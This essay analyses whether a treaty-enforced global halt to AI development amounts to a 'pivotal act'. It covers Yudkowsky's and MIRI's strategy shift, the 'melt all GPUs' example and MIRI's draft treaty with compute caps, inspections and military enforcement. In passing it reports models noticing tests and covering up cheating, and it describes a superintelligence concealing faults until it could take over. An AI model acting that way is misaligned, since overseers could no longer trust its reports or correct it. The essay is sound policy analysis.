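# Is a Globally Enforced Halt to AI Development a Pivotal Act in Disguise?

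## Two plans to stop AI everywhere, and the claim that they are one

In writing about AI safety, a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's prospects, typically by preventing anyone from building a catastrophic AI. Writers first discussed AI-enabled pivotal acts, in which one developer gets a powerful AI before its rivals do and uses it to stop all of them, for instance by having it destroy the world's AI chips. An enforced halt would seek a similar result through governments, which would ban the development of more capable AI worldwide and back the ban with inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, military force.

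Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, is the best-known voice in the discussions of both plans. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. For years he and MIRI had more hope in a solution that used AI itself, but since 2023 they have campaigned for a halt by treaty. The disguise claim holds that the second plan is the first under another name, and that the objections to the first also apply to the second.

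### Why a ban would have to hold everywhere

Both plans rest on the belief that a single artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI that far exceeds humans at cognitive work, would probably kill everyone if anybody built it before people knew how to control it.

Part of the reason is how developers make these systems. Engineers write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers inside the AI until it behaves roughly as they want, rather than writing the AI itself line by line. This process is called a training run, and for the largest systems it uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. They sit in data centres, large buildings with the electricity and cooling the chips need. People in the field call the computing power "compute" and count it in floating-point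 operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

Nobody picks the numbers, so nobody can tell from them what the system will do in a new situation. Alignment is the work of making an AI reliably pursue what its makers intend. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), an essay for general readers, gives roughly the following argument for pessimism about alignment. AI could pass human ability through a research breakthrough, or because AIs become good enough at improving AIs that each generation builds a stronger one. Some methods that control the weaker systems will then fail on the stronger ones. Engineers normally find such faults by trial and error, but a system much cleverer than its makers might hide its faults until it could win, and there would be no second attempt. Even if it hated nobody, people could die because its goals left no room for them, or because it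 wanted to stop them from ever building a competitor.

Yudkowsky adds that current models often recognise when someone is testing them and sometimes cover up cheating. That is decent evidence for the step about concealment but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would set out to exterminate its makers, and the argument needs both. A review in Lawfare, an American outlet on law and security, judged the central thesis unproven because it depends on several open questions. Specialists who take the danger seriously also differ widely on its size, and the same person sometimes gives different estimates. *The Problem*, an introduction to the case for alarm, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years at 10%, and elsewhere putting the existential threat above 50%.

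If the premise is right, though, it matters very little where the fatal system runs. Yudkowsky argues that if data centres were legal only in Iceland, companies could use them to build the system that kills everybody else. He sorts dangerous products by how far the harm travels. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would let them decide whether to use it. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, a city or country can make its own rules. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, he thinks countries should regulate it by treaty. When the backers of a proposed American ban on new data centres asked his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence can kill you just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added a limit on exporting GPUs.

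Stopping one company fails for a related reason. If a government ruined one AI developer, competitors would buy the chips that developer no longer needed, and Nvidia, the dominant supplier, would still sell every chip it could make. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would replace him. Yudkowsky contrasts this with coal, where each power station that campaigners block means a little less carbon in the air. He argues that cutting AI research by 5% would slightly delay the same outcome, not save 5% of the victims.

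This last step is somewhat too quick, because delay has value if people do something useful with the time. MIRI itself has argued that alignment research needs policy to give it more years. For similar reasons, some commenters on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* thought it undersold local measures. But delay still leaves the danger in place wherever the rules do not reach, so anyone who accepts the premise will look for something that works on every company and country at once. A sufficiently powerful machine or a sufficiently strong agreement among governments might do that. Both plans would work by controlling chips, which are expensive, hard to make and easier to find than ideas.

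### From destroying the chips to banning their use

MIRI began with the opposite goal. According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the theory that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this theory was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its head, wrote that MIRI's latest research push had largely failed.

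The talk of destroying all GPUs dates from the gloomy period that followed. In 2021 Yudkowsky used it, in discussions with other researchers, as an example of what a powerful and obedient AI might do to stop other people from building a disobedient one. In June 2022 he argued in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" that whoever first controlled an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with something like the breadth of human ability, would have to use it for a pivotal act. He gave "burn all GPUs" as an example but denied advocating that particular act. He also dismissed the idea that humanity could just decide not to build AGI. He wrote that restraint by the leading actors would only postpone the disaster unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

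Nine months later he asked for something close to that exception. His March 2023 essay in TIME called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, which states would enforce, if necessary, with an airstrike on a rogue data centre. According to MIRI, the essay was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

MIRI followed him in 2023, according to the strategy update it published in January 2024. Its first objective was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Until recently, it said, such an agreement had seemed so obviously difficult to make and enforce that it had much more hope in a solution that relied on aligned AI. It said it changed its mind because it had less hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and because the public and politicians had proved more willing to listen than it expected. In the meantime,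 ChatGPT had come out, and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement that put extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI still considered policy work very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. One of its researchers disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research remained MIRI's real strength.

Two later documents confirm the turn. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (12 April 2024) described a "major shift in focus" toward public communication and policy. MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* (29 May 2024) stated the objective of convincing the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) worldwide. A footnote added that never building smarter-than-human systems would be a tragedy, and that humanity should build them once it knows how to do so safely.

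In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would count it a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty that shut AI down, according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. The book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Another page there, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, states that the signatories might have to use military force against a country that pressed ahead. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published in April 2026, Yudkowsky defends such state force as lawful and predictable, and rejects private violence for the same cause.

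### Three things the disguise claim could mean

In a 2023 exchange on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, two people talked past each other about what counts as a pivotal act. In *My current theory of change to mitigate existential risk by misaligned ASI*, a writer who uses the name mesaoptimizer listed two ways to delay ASI, "unilateral pivotal acts" and government-backed efforts to slow research. An act is unilateral when one actor decides on it without the agreement of the people it affects. mesaoptimizer wanted to avoid such acts because they would damage trust and speed up the race, and expected government-backed efforts to do neither. A commenter objected that pivotal acts are not inherently unilateral. mesaoptimizer replied that the phrase had meant acts with superhumanly powerful tools, which would surprise almost everyone with any influence over world affairs,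 even if a government agency carried them out. The commenter still maintained that "a conventional moratorium that actually helps is also a pivotal act".

They could both be right, because the commenter was asking whether a halt fits the definition of a pivotal act, while mesaoptimizer was asking whether it does the same harm. mesaoptimizer later withdrew the post's reasoning, though not most of its claims, so the post is better evidence of how people frame the choice than of which option is safer. The commenter did not mean the comparison as an accusation. If a halt is a pivotal act, that could mean either that a halt is worse than it looks or that pivotal acts are better than their reputation.

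The disguise claim has three readings. The commenter's is the definitional reading, that an enforced halt meets the definition of a pivotal act. One can test this by checking the halt against each definition people have used, including those that require a powerful AI to carry out the act. Very little follows from the result alone. For example, ending a plague that threatened everyone would also change humanity's prospects decisively, and nobody would object to it for that reason.

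On the moral reading, the halt has the features that made people object to pivotal acts. This reading matters more, but it is harder to test because the objections are of several kinds and the halt may be open to only some of them. It also doesn't depend on the definition of a pivotal act, since a critic can find the same faults in a treaty without using the term. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, opposes a global pause partly on the ground that the machinery to enforce it would make permanent worldwide tyranny more likely.

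The historical reading is that the advocates have kept their aim and changed only their method. MIRI's own words give this some support. In its strategy update, MIRI welcomes the possibility of a project "squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period", the time when somebody might build a fatal AI, and it had earlier used the same phrase for what the first aligned AI ought to achieve. The two reasons it gave for the change are judgements about what might work, not moral objections to settling the matter with a powerful machine. Still, a shared aim proves less than a suspicious reader may think. Someone who gives up burglary for a job still wants money, but that doesn't make the job wrong. If the faults of pivotal acts lay in the method, changing the method could remove them.

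### Why the answer matters

A more general worry is that altruists who believe everyone's survival depends on their actions can start to see consent, law and the lives of a few bystanders as minor by comparison. The AI-enabled pivotal act is close to the purest case of this temptation, since a handful of people would decide the future of the species because they trusted their own judgement and had the means. If the enforced halt is morally the same, its advocates are asking governments to give in to that temptation on their behalf. A developer could also use the comparison to justify a pivotal act. If they think the treaty is acceptable but negotiations fail, they might reason that stopping AI everywhere on their own is no worse.

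The worry became concrete in April 2026, when a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) reported that the 20-year-old whom police arrested had a manifesto warning of human extinction by AI, and that some people online blamed "AI doomers" for the attack. Fortune also pointed to a much broader and milder hostility to AI. Yudkowsky's essay was largely a reply to the charge against "doomers", and his main argument was that such violence cannot work, because AI development would continue without its victim. Several readers found this unsettling and asked whether he would approve of terrorism that did work. According to one of them, he said no and linked to his older essay on why ends do not justify means among humans.

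Those readers' observation applies directly to pivotal acts. Futility is a good argument against throwing a petrol bomb, but not against using an AI that really could destroy every AI chip on Earth. Anyone who thinks that act would be wrong, but that a treaty with the same effect would not be, needs another reason for distinguishing them.

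## What counts as a pivotal act

The definition people usually cite comes from *Pivotal act*, a page Yudkowsky wrote around 2015 for Arbital, a website where he was assembling background reading on alignment. He used the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The time scale is so long because he thinks a superintelligence, good or bad, would settle the whole future. The opposite of a pivotal act is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference on the same time scale.

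Nobody can check a billion-year forecast, so in practice people rely on a second definition from the same page: a pivotal act upsets the current game board, meaning it decisively settles a win or drastically raises the chance of one. The two definitions don't quite agree. Raising humanity's chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% would have an enormous expected benefit over a billion years, yet Yudkowsky classes a change of that size as highly desirable but not pivotal, because it doesn't change the kind of situation humanity is in.

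Yudkowsky explains what counts as pivotal with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for fatal ones, and the other cards are ordinary AI products, which do nothing to stop the next card from coming. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, but one that slowed the dealing by 1% would not. A joker that kept any ace from ever appearing would matter hugely, though he adds that it would not necessarily be good. An enforced halt could resemble any of these. A halt that some developers evade slows the dealing, one that gives researchers time to solve alignment turns black aces red, and a permanent one is the joker.

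### A guarded term

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that he asks people not to stretch its definition because he expects them to be tempted to. For example, if a funder who fears extinction offers grants for AI safety, applicants will find it much easier to write about truck drivers who lose their jobs to robots. One applicant might argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an arms race. Each step may be true, but the paper is still one tiny influence among thousands. He also objects to applying the term to an AI so restricted that it can only prove theorems its operators chose in advance. Such an AI might be wonderful for mathematics, but nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would save the world.

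In a later LessWrong discussion, one reader objected that a writer can't declare it rude to stretch a phrase that hardly anyone has heard of. The reader also guessed that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage the Arbital page describes were about half a dozen people at MIRI's office. Another replied that people discuss the term only because Yudkowsky thought the concept important, so it would be odd to refuse to learn what he meant. Both points seem fair. The page is good evidence of what Yudkowsky and MIRI mean by a pivotal act, but much weaker evidence of what their critics mean.

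The definition also changed in November 2021. Until then, "pivotal" covered disasters too, so an AI that took over the universe and killed everyone would have caused a pivotal event. In a LessWrong discussion that month, one participant complained that this muddled simple questions, such as how hard pivotal acts tend to be, because destroying the world looks far easier than saving it. With Yudkowsky's agreement, the participant edited the page by 16 November to limit pivotal acts to good events.

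This edit makes the term awkward to use as an accusation. Under the current definition, someone who calls a halt a pivotal act grants that it worked and that the result was good. A treaty that collapsed after five years or ended in permanent tyranny would not normally qualify. Nobody can know beforehand how a treaty will turn out, so a critic can at most say that its supporters are attempting a pivotal act.

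### Whether the act needs an AI

Arbital's definition of a pivotal act does not require a powerful AI. The first item on its list of potential pivotal acts is enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are significantly smarter than the smartest unenhanced people, which would not have to involve AI. Many people nonetheless take the term to mean something done with a powerful AI, and some say that Yudkowsky intended this.

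The other items do involve a limited "Task AGI" that carries out particular jobs. It might prevent every hostile superintelligence from arising, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. It might develop nanotechnology, or molecular-scale engineering, as a route to one of the other acts. Or it might upload people by scanning their brains and running them as software. Yudkowsky imagines fifty uploaded researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed. They could still fail to solve alignment, but he counts the upload as pivotal because they would no longer be racing the rest of the world at equal speed and would have almost unlimited time to check their work.

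His examples of acts that are not pivotal include curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture in mathematics) and making a billion dollars on the stock market. These could all be good, but AI developers would carry on as before.

He also lists two borderline cases. One is a widely used gene therapy that raises everyone to the equivalent of an IQ of at least 120. The other is a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies, which is the closest example on the page to an enforced halt. Yudkowsky doesn't explain why this second case is only borderline. A likely reason is that monitoring alone doesn't stop anything, since a world government could watch every data centre and still allow the fatal project, or run it. An enforced halt would include the ban that this example lacks, though it would leave states separate.

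The association with AI comes partly from the page's main purpose, which is to help people decide what sort of AI to build. Yudkowsky wanted to find a pivotal act such that an AI that did it, but not certain other things, would be much safer to build. Safety is trivial if the AI doesn't have to do anything pivotal, and he gives the example of a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it.

The other source is his belief that people could not manage a pivotal act on their own. In September 2021 he told Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, that if such an act didn't require superintelligence then "we could go do that thing right now", but that apparently no such act existed. This is a claim about what people can do, and it could be false without changing what "pivotal act" means. In *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, he wrote about the act and the AGI together, so a reader who learned the term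 there would reasonably think that the AI was part of the definition.

### Melting the GPUs

Yudkowsky gave Ngo what has become the standard example of a pivotal act. He expected that, even if things went well, only a few actors would have AGI for a period of three months to two years. After that, too many would have it, and one of them would increase its capability to a level that killed everyone. Somebody therefore had to use that period to prevent this. In the example, an AI builds nanosystems, tiny machines that copy themselves in the open air. They spread across the Earth, melt the GPUs, and do nothing else.

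The last condition is the hardest, because the machines would have to recognise chips in all kinds of surroundings without harming people or damaging vital infrastructure. Yudkowsky thought this would take far more alignment work than the easiest pivotal act. He told Ngo that he had a more manageable act in mind but did not name it, so nobody else can judge it. He used the GPU example as a stand-in for how powerful the act must be and how far outside acceptable politics it would lie. In *AGI Ruin* he called the example a mild overestimate of the power required. He also admitted that disowning it gave him a convenient answer to anyone it outraged.

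Others doubted that even this would be enough. In the November 2021 discussion, one participant pointed out that CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, can do much of the same work. Chip designers might also learn how the nanosystems detected GPUs and disguise their products. Someone replied that whoever controlled such machines could take further action. Another participant expected the nearest government to arrest the developers and take their AI. Yudkowsky answered that a developer who could melt GPUs could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to. But he admitted he saw no realistic way for a developer to get into this position, short of something like an emergency pact between Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Singapore. The other participant doubted that a small state could hold out after destroying so much of other people's property.

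This exchange brings the GPU example much closer to a treaty. Melting every chip once would leave the factories and designs in place, so the machines or their owners would have to keep people in every country from connecting new chips, year after year, and deal with anyone who tried to cheat. Inspectors would have the same job under a treaty. The standard example of a single decisive act therefore includes an enforced halt.

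### Why a weak AI would not be enough

A developer would prefer to perform a pivotal act with a weak AI, which is safe because it can't do much. Yudkowsky uses "pivotal weak act" for something that such an AI could do and that would still stop everyone else from building a fatal one. In *AGI Ruin*, he states flatly that no such acts exist.

He argues that competitors will catch up before long, so the AI has to do something that stops them. They don't want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as the developer. If the developer could stop them by ordinary means, it could do so now without an AI. The AI must therefore do something that its makers could not work out for themselves. An AI that can do this is too capable to be safe through weakness alone, so its makers have to depend on having aligned it. He mocks the alternative of having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on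 Twitter, which he says might improve public debate but would not stop Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later.

Yudkowsky also set a low safety standard for the strong AI. In *AGI Ruin*, he would accept one that carried out the pivotal engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Accepting that risk makes sense only if the alternative is near-certain extinction. It also shows that the label "pivotal" is little guide to whether the means are acceptable.

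This argument is fairly persuasive when applied to companies. One AI company can't send police into another's data centre, and it has few other ways to make a competitor stop. The argument is much weaker for states, which are not on roughly the same level as the developers they regulate. A government can close a data centre on its territory today, and enough governments acting together could close nearly all of them, without running any dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's doubts about this were political. In November 2021 he complained that there were no "grownups in government" who would understand why something pivotal was necessary. If MIRI's treaty worked, it would be the human act he had been unable to find, and his claim about weak AIs could still be true.

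### Bombing the chip factories

In the same month, someone proposed an act that involved no AI, which was to launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor factory on Earth. Yudkowsky replied that this was big, but that he would not call it pivotal. Within a generation people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would let them build AGI on the old chips, so the world would be different but not obviously better.

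The person who had proposed bombing the factories objected that if AI were going to kill everyone in six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment, which seemed pivotal enough. The objection is reasonable, since Yudkowsky's own example of the uploaded researchers is also pivotal because of the time it provides. But the uploaded researchers would have thousands of years, while the factories would be gone for perhaps ten. An example that does count comes later in the thread, where nanosystems melt the GPU farms and then prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock", whereas bombing the factories would cause only a short and costly delay.

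Yudkowsky rejected the bombing because its effects would not last. He did not object that it lacked an AI, and his reply did not depend on the enormous number of people it would kill. By the same standard, a treaty could be pivotal without AI and with far less violence, as long as it kept working.

A later LessWrong discussion made the condition more exact. One participant had noticed people using the term for anything that delayed AGI by a few years or decades. Another answered that such a delay could be pivotal if it came with a plan for using the time. If a second project would save the world as long as humanity survived for six years after AGI arrived, then six years would be enough. Without a second project, the delay has to last as long as it turns out to be needed.

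### Whether a halt qualifies

MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes a treaty with no fixed end date that would hold back ASI "until such a time as it can be developed safely". If the treaty lasted until people knew how to build ASI safely, and they then used that knowledge, the halt would easily meet the Arbital definition. If it only slowed the leading companies by a few years, it would probably be one of the stretched cases that Yudkowsky was guarding against.

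The exchange under *My current theory of change to mitigate existential risk* also covered whether a moratorium could last. The commenter who counted a helpful moratorium as a pivotal act saw no physical reason it couldn't last as long as necessary, because "GPUs don't grow on trees". But they expected a moratorium enforced with the tools then available to end before alignment research had caught up. They wanted limited AIs to help, for example by improving cybersecurity and the control of compute.

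By contrast, mesaoptimizer kept the term for acts that use superhuman tools. They considered all such acts unilateral because they could hardly imagine agreement on one inside a single American intelligence agency, let alone between the United States and the European Union. They also offered to find a more precise term. On this narrower usage, a treaty that governments negotiate in public and enforce with inspectors and ordinary armed forces is not a pivotal act. The distinction becomes less clear if the inspectors use the commenter's limited AIs to find hidden data centres, because someone would have to decide how capable those AIs could become before the halt turned into what mesaoptimizer wanted to avoid.

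The phrase "AI-enabled pivotal act" avoids some of this confusion. In another LessWrong discussion, someone who had defended such acts wrote that they now preferred international agreements to ban dangerous technology. They had usually imagined an act that didn't physically interfere with anyone. An aligned AI would help develop fast emulations of human brains, which would then build a fully aligned superintelligence. Their opponent had described the general idea as a superintelligent weapon for imposing one's will by force. That description fits melting everyone's GPUs but not building brain emulations, at least if the developers are far enough ahead to finish before anyone else endangers the world. So even a pivotal act in the narrow sense can avoid the coercion that many people object to.

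Some people would rather drop the term. One LessWrong commenter argued that it artificially separates pivotal actions from all others, which pushes people to think up heroic ones. The commenter compared AI to a nuclear power plant. A SWAT team that stormed the control room at Chernobyl and shut down the reactor would have prevented the disaster, but such plants are safe mostly because many separate precautions keep one failure from spreading. A defender of the term replied that this is a very general rule, and that people who rely on it too heavily will die if AI is the exception. Another participant valued the term because it helps people spot vague plans that sound helpful but would never end the danger, even if people carried out all of them.

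The complaint about heroism applies only partly to an enforced halt. The everyday work would consist of many modest precautions, but the plan still depends on one enormous political decision that few governments have shown any sign of making. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch, a critic of pivotal acts, describes a pivotal act as "a single, large world-changing act" and prefers a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions each do part of the work. An enforced halt is hard to classify in these terms because a treaty has many participants, but they all carry out one agreed plan.

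Under the broad definition, any successful halt is a pivotal act, because success means lasting long enough and ending well. Under mesaoptimizer's narrow definition, an ordinary treaty is not a pivotal act. Read as a claim about definitions, the disguise claim is therefore true in the first case and false in the second, but neither answer shows whether a halt would be right. The broad definition also includes making people smarter, which need not harm anyone, and both definitions exclude a nuclear attack on every chip factory in the world.

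## What an enforced global halt would require

Yudkowsky's TIME essay called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down every large GPU cluster and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, lowering the cap over the years because better methods get more ability out of the same computation. They would also track every GPU sold and make agreements to stop the banned work from moving abroad. He could imagine one exception, for AIs trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology and not on text from the internet, but he would drop it if it complicated matters.

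Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that if intelligence agencies found a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, the members should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and be willing to destroy the data centre with an airstrike. He wanted governments to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and allied nuclear powers to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

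Some readers thought Yudkowsky was proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He replied, in notes included in later copies of the essay, that he meant a conventional strike on the data centre, and that the nuclear risk lay in how the other country might retaliate. He thought the allies should go ahead even if that country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them, but he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He also wanted the allies to announce their intentions well in advance, because he thought a lack of such clarity had started both world wars.

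The clarification rules out the most alarming reading, but the policy remains extremely dangerous because it would require governments to bomb a nuclear power that has promised to retaliate. Yudkowsky granted that an alliance that threatened non-signatories in this way would be extraordinary, and he did not expect any government to adopt the plan. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay opposed bombing data centres but respected his bluntness, and thought that anyone who wants such a treaty to work has to support violence if diplomacy fails.

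The essay did not specify what size of training run counts as "large", who would decide that somebody had broken the rules, or what governments would have to try before an airstrike. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers these questions in fifteen articles. It describes many of its numbers as guesses and acknowledges that its writers are not well versed in international law.

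### Limits on training and chips

The draft defines ASI as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has this ability, or reliably predict it before training. MIRI therefore uses the amount of computation as a substitute, because inspectors can measure it.

MIRI's proposed agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and get approval, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the longer version that MIRI published in November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the permitted computation to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025. MIRI set the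 limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms. It compares the limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap ships they already had.

Developers have released many existing models for anyone to download, so no treaty could recall them all. The draft lets people keep using existing models but limits post-training (further training of a finished model) to 10²³ FLOP.

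The other main control is on the chips. MIRI's proposal would give governments 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips and bring it into a declared site under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The threshold also fits the training limits, since MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. A banned run on unmonitored chips would therefore be possible but very slow.

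Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing chatbots. This is gentler than the TIME essay's proposal to shut down the large clusters altogether. It is also gentler than melting the GPUs, but it requires much more supervision because inspectors have to know what the chips are doing. They could station people at the sites, install cameras, measure the chips' electricity use, or rerun a sample of the declared work. They could also make the owners connect the chips with slow cables, because training currently requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. Where none of this gave enough assurance, the owners would have to switch the chips off.

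In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), one of the November report's authors, acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. The report narrowed the problem by assuming that people could not advance ASI much just by running the models of August 2025, a judgement now more than a year old. MIRI warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer AI progress continued before a treaty.

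Inspectors would also have to find hidden chips, which is harder when the clusters are small. MIRI thinks a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The limit of 16 is therefore well below what foreign intelligence agencies could reliably detect. Enforcing it would depend on each country's own police, sales records and reporting laws, which are least useful when the government itself is cheating. New chips would be easier to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced ones and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.

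The armed forces would get no exemption from the training limits. But the draft allows different inspection methods at sites that matter for national security, and MIRI expects military and intelligence agencies to resist having foreigners in their data centres. The concession is sensible if the aim is to get signatures, although a rival would most suspect a secret project at these same sites.

### Limits on research and researchers

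Limits on computation would soon fail if people kept learning to do more with less of it, so Article VIII restricts research as well. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website covers better methods for building the most capable models, ways to train an AI across scattered or ordinary computers, and research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. It also covers improvements to AI chips and how they are made. An international agency would classify this research as either controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research, and the parties could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research.

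Melting the GPUs would leave computer scientists free to publish better algorithms, but the treaty could make that an offence.

Each country would need an agency to explain the limits to researchers and punish those who ignored them. International staff could interview people who used to do restricted research, place auditors in organisations that might return to it, and monitor the researchers' employment and whereabouts. MIRI considers this feasible because few people do the most important work. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. It also suggests paying researchers to do something else, as Western governments did for Soviet nuclear scientists after the Cold War. In a footnote, it suggests that governments consider making the deliberate pursuit of ASI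 a crime against humanity.

The November version of Article VIII is narrower, restricting only research that would materially advance ASI or make the treaty harder to verify. It encourages work on particular applications such as drug discovery and climate models. Officials would monitor former researchers' employment but no longer their whereabouts, and a researcher's own government could oversee the interviews. These changes would spare many people who have nothing to do with ASI, but officials would find it harder to decide which research to restrict, because a method developed for drug discovery might also improve general models.

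### The agency and its council

The website draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to run the treaty, with a structure copied from the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. All parties would meet in a conference at least once a year to set general policy and the budget, with one vote each. A Technical Secretariat would do the daily work, and a 15-member Executive Council would sit between it and the conference.

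Five of those seats would go to the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The conference would elect the other ten members for two-year terms, with seats spread among the regions of the world. Each of the five can veto a Security Council resolution, but on the ISIA's council they would have one vote each, like every other member, so the others could outvote even the United States and China together. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but appointing or dismissing the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, would need two-thirds. Ten members would have to be present for any vote.

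The Director-General would serve four years and could serve a second term. If waiting would create a security risk, they could immediately change the limits on training, the size of the clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council would seek consensus for 24 hours and, if it found none, decide by a majority of the members present and voting. If only ten attended and all voted, six countries could extend a rule that bound the whole membership.

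There is a good reason for this emergency power, since a treaty that took months to amend would be useless if someone discovered a way to train dangerous AIs on a tenth of the computation. But it would also let one official, the Director-General, make a training run illegal while it was still going on. The Director-General would have no troops and could not order an attack, but the limits they set would help determine when a member could launch one.

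### Inspections and disputes

Most of the evidence of cheating would come from the members' own intelligence services. Members would promise not to interfere with the satellites and other remote surveillance they use to check one another's compliance, and not to hide their AI work from that surveillance. They would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The draft encourages, but does not require, members to watch non-members too.

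Given credible information about a suspicious site, the council could approve a challenge inspection by majority vote. The country concerned would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected country and the one that requested the inspection would have to approve the team, which protects secrets but lets a cheating country dispute the choice of inspectors. To prevent this, under the draft, the ISIA would keep lists of inspectors the parties have already accepted. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council raised the limit.

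A member that suspected another of a breach could also start a formal dispute. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If this didn't settle the matter, the council could investigate. If it found a breach, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

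### Who may attack, and after what

Article XII covers Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, the seizure of chip clusters, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware or supporting facilities. The targets named are all equipment and buildings, not researchers, but the list is only illustrative. The article does not mention nuclear weapons, but its requirement that any action be proportionate seems to exclude them, and the commentary refers to "narrowly targeted airstrikes".

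Any single party may take such action if it has credible evidence that a state or someone else, inside or outside the treaty, is working on ASI in breach of the rules or is about to. The council may recommend an attack, but the attacker doesn't need its permission or a Security Council resolution. The article doesn't name anyone to judge beforehand whether the evidence is credible. It is rather odd that the ISIA needs a majority vote to inspect a data centre when one of its members could bomb it without any vote.

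A definition near the start of the treaty makes the condition easier to meet than it sounds. Any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An attacker therefore wouldn't have to show that anyone wanted to build ASI. Evidence of an unauthorised training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would be enough, and a smaller run might be enough after an emergency change by the Director-General.

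The attacker would still have to show that force was necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Under the draft, members should first try measures such as trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. But the draft waives this in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", again without specifying who decides whether a situation qualifies. The whole case for the treaty is that a fatal AI might arrive with little warning, so a government that wanted to skip the earlier steps could usually find an argument for it.

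Other limits apply once an attack begins. The attacker must keep harm to civilians low "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It must not use the attack to take territory, change a government or seize resources, and must not occupy the country permanently. As soon as security permits, it must state publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It must stop when the ISIA certifies that the work has ended, when the target has given up or lost its equipment, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed.

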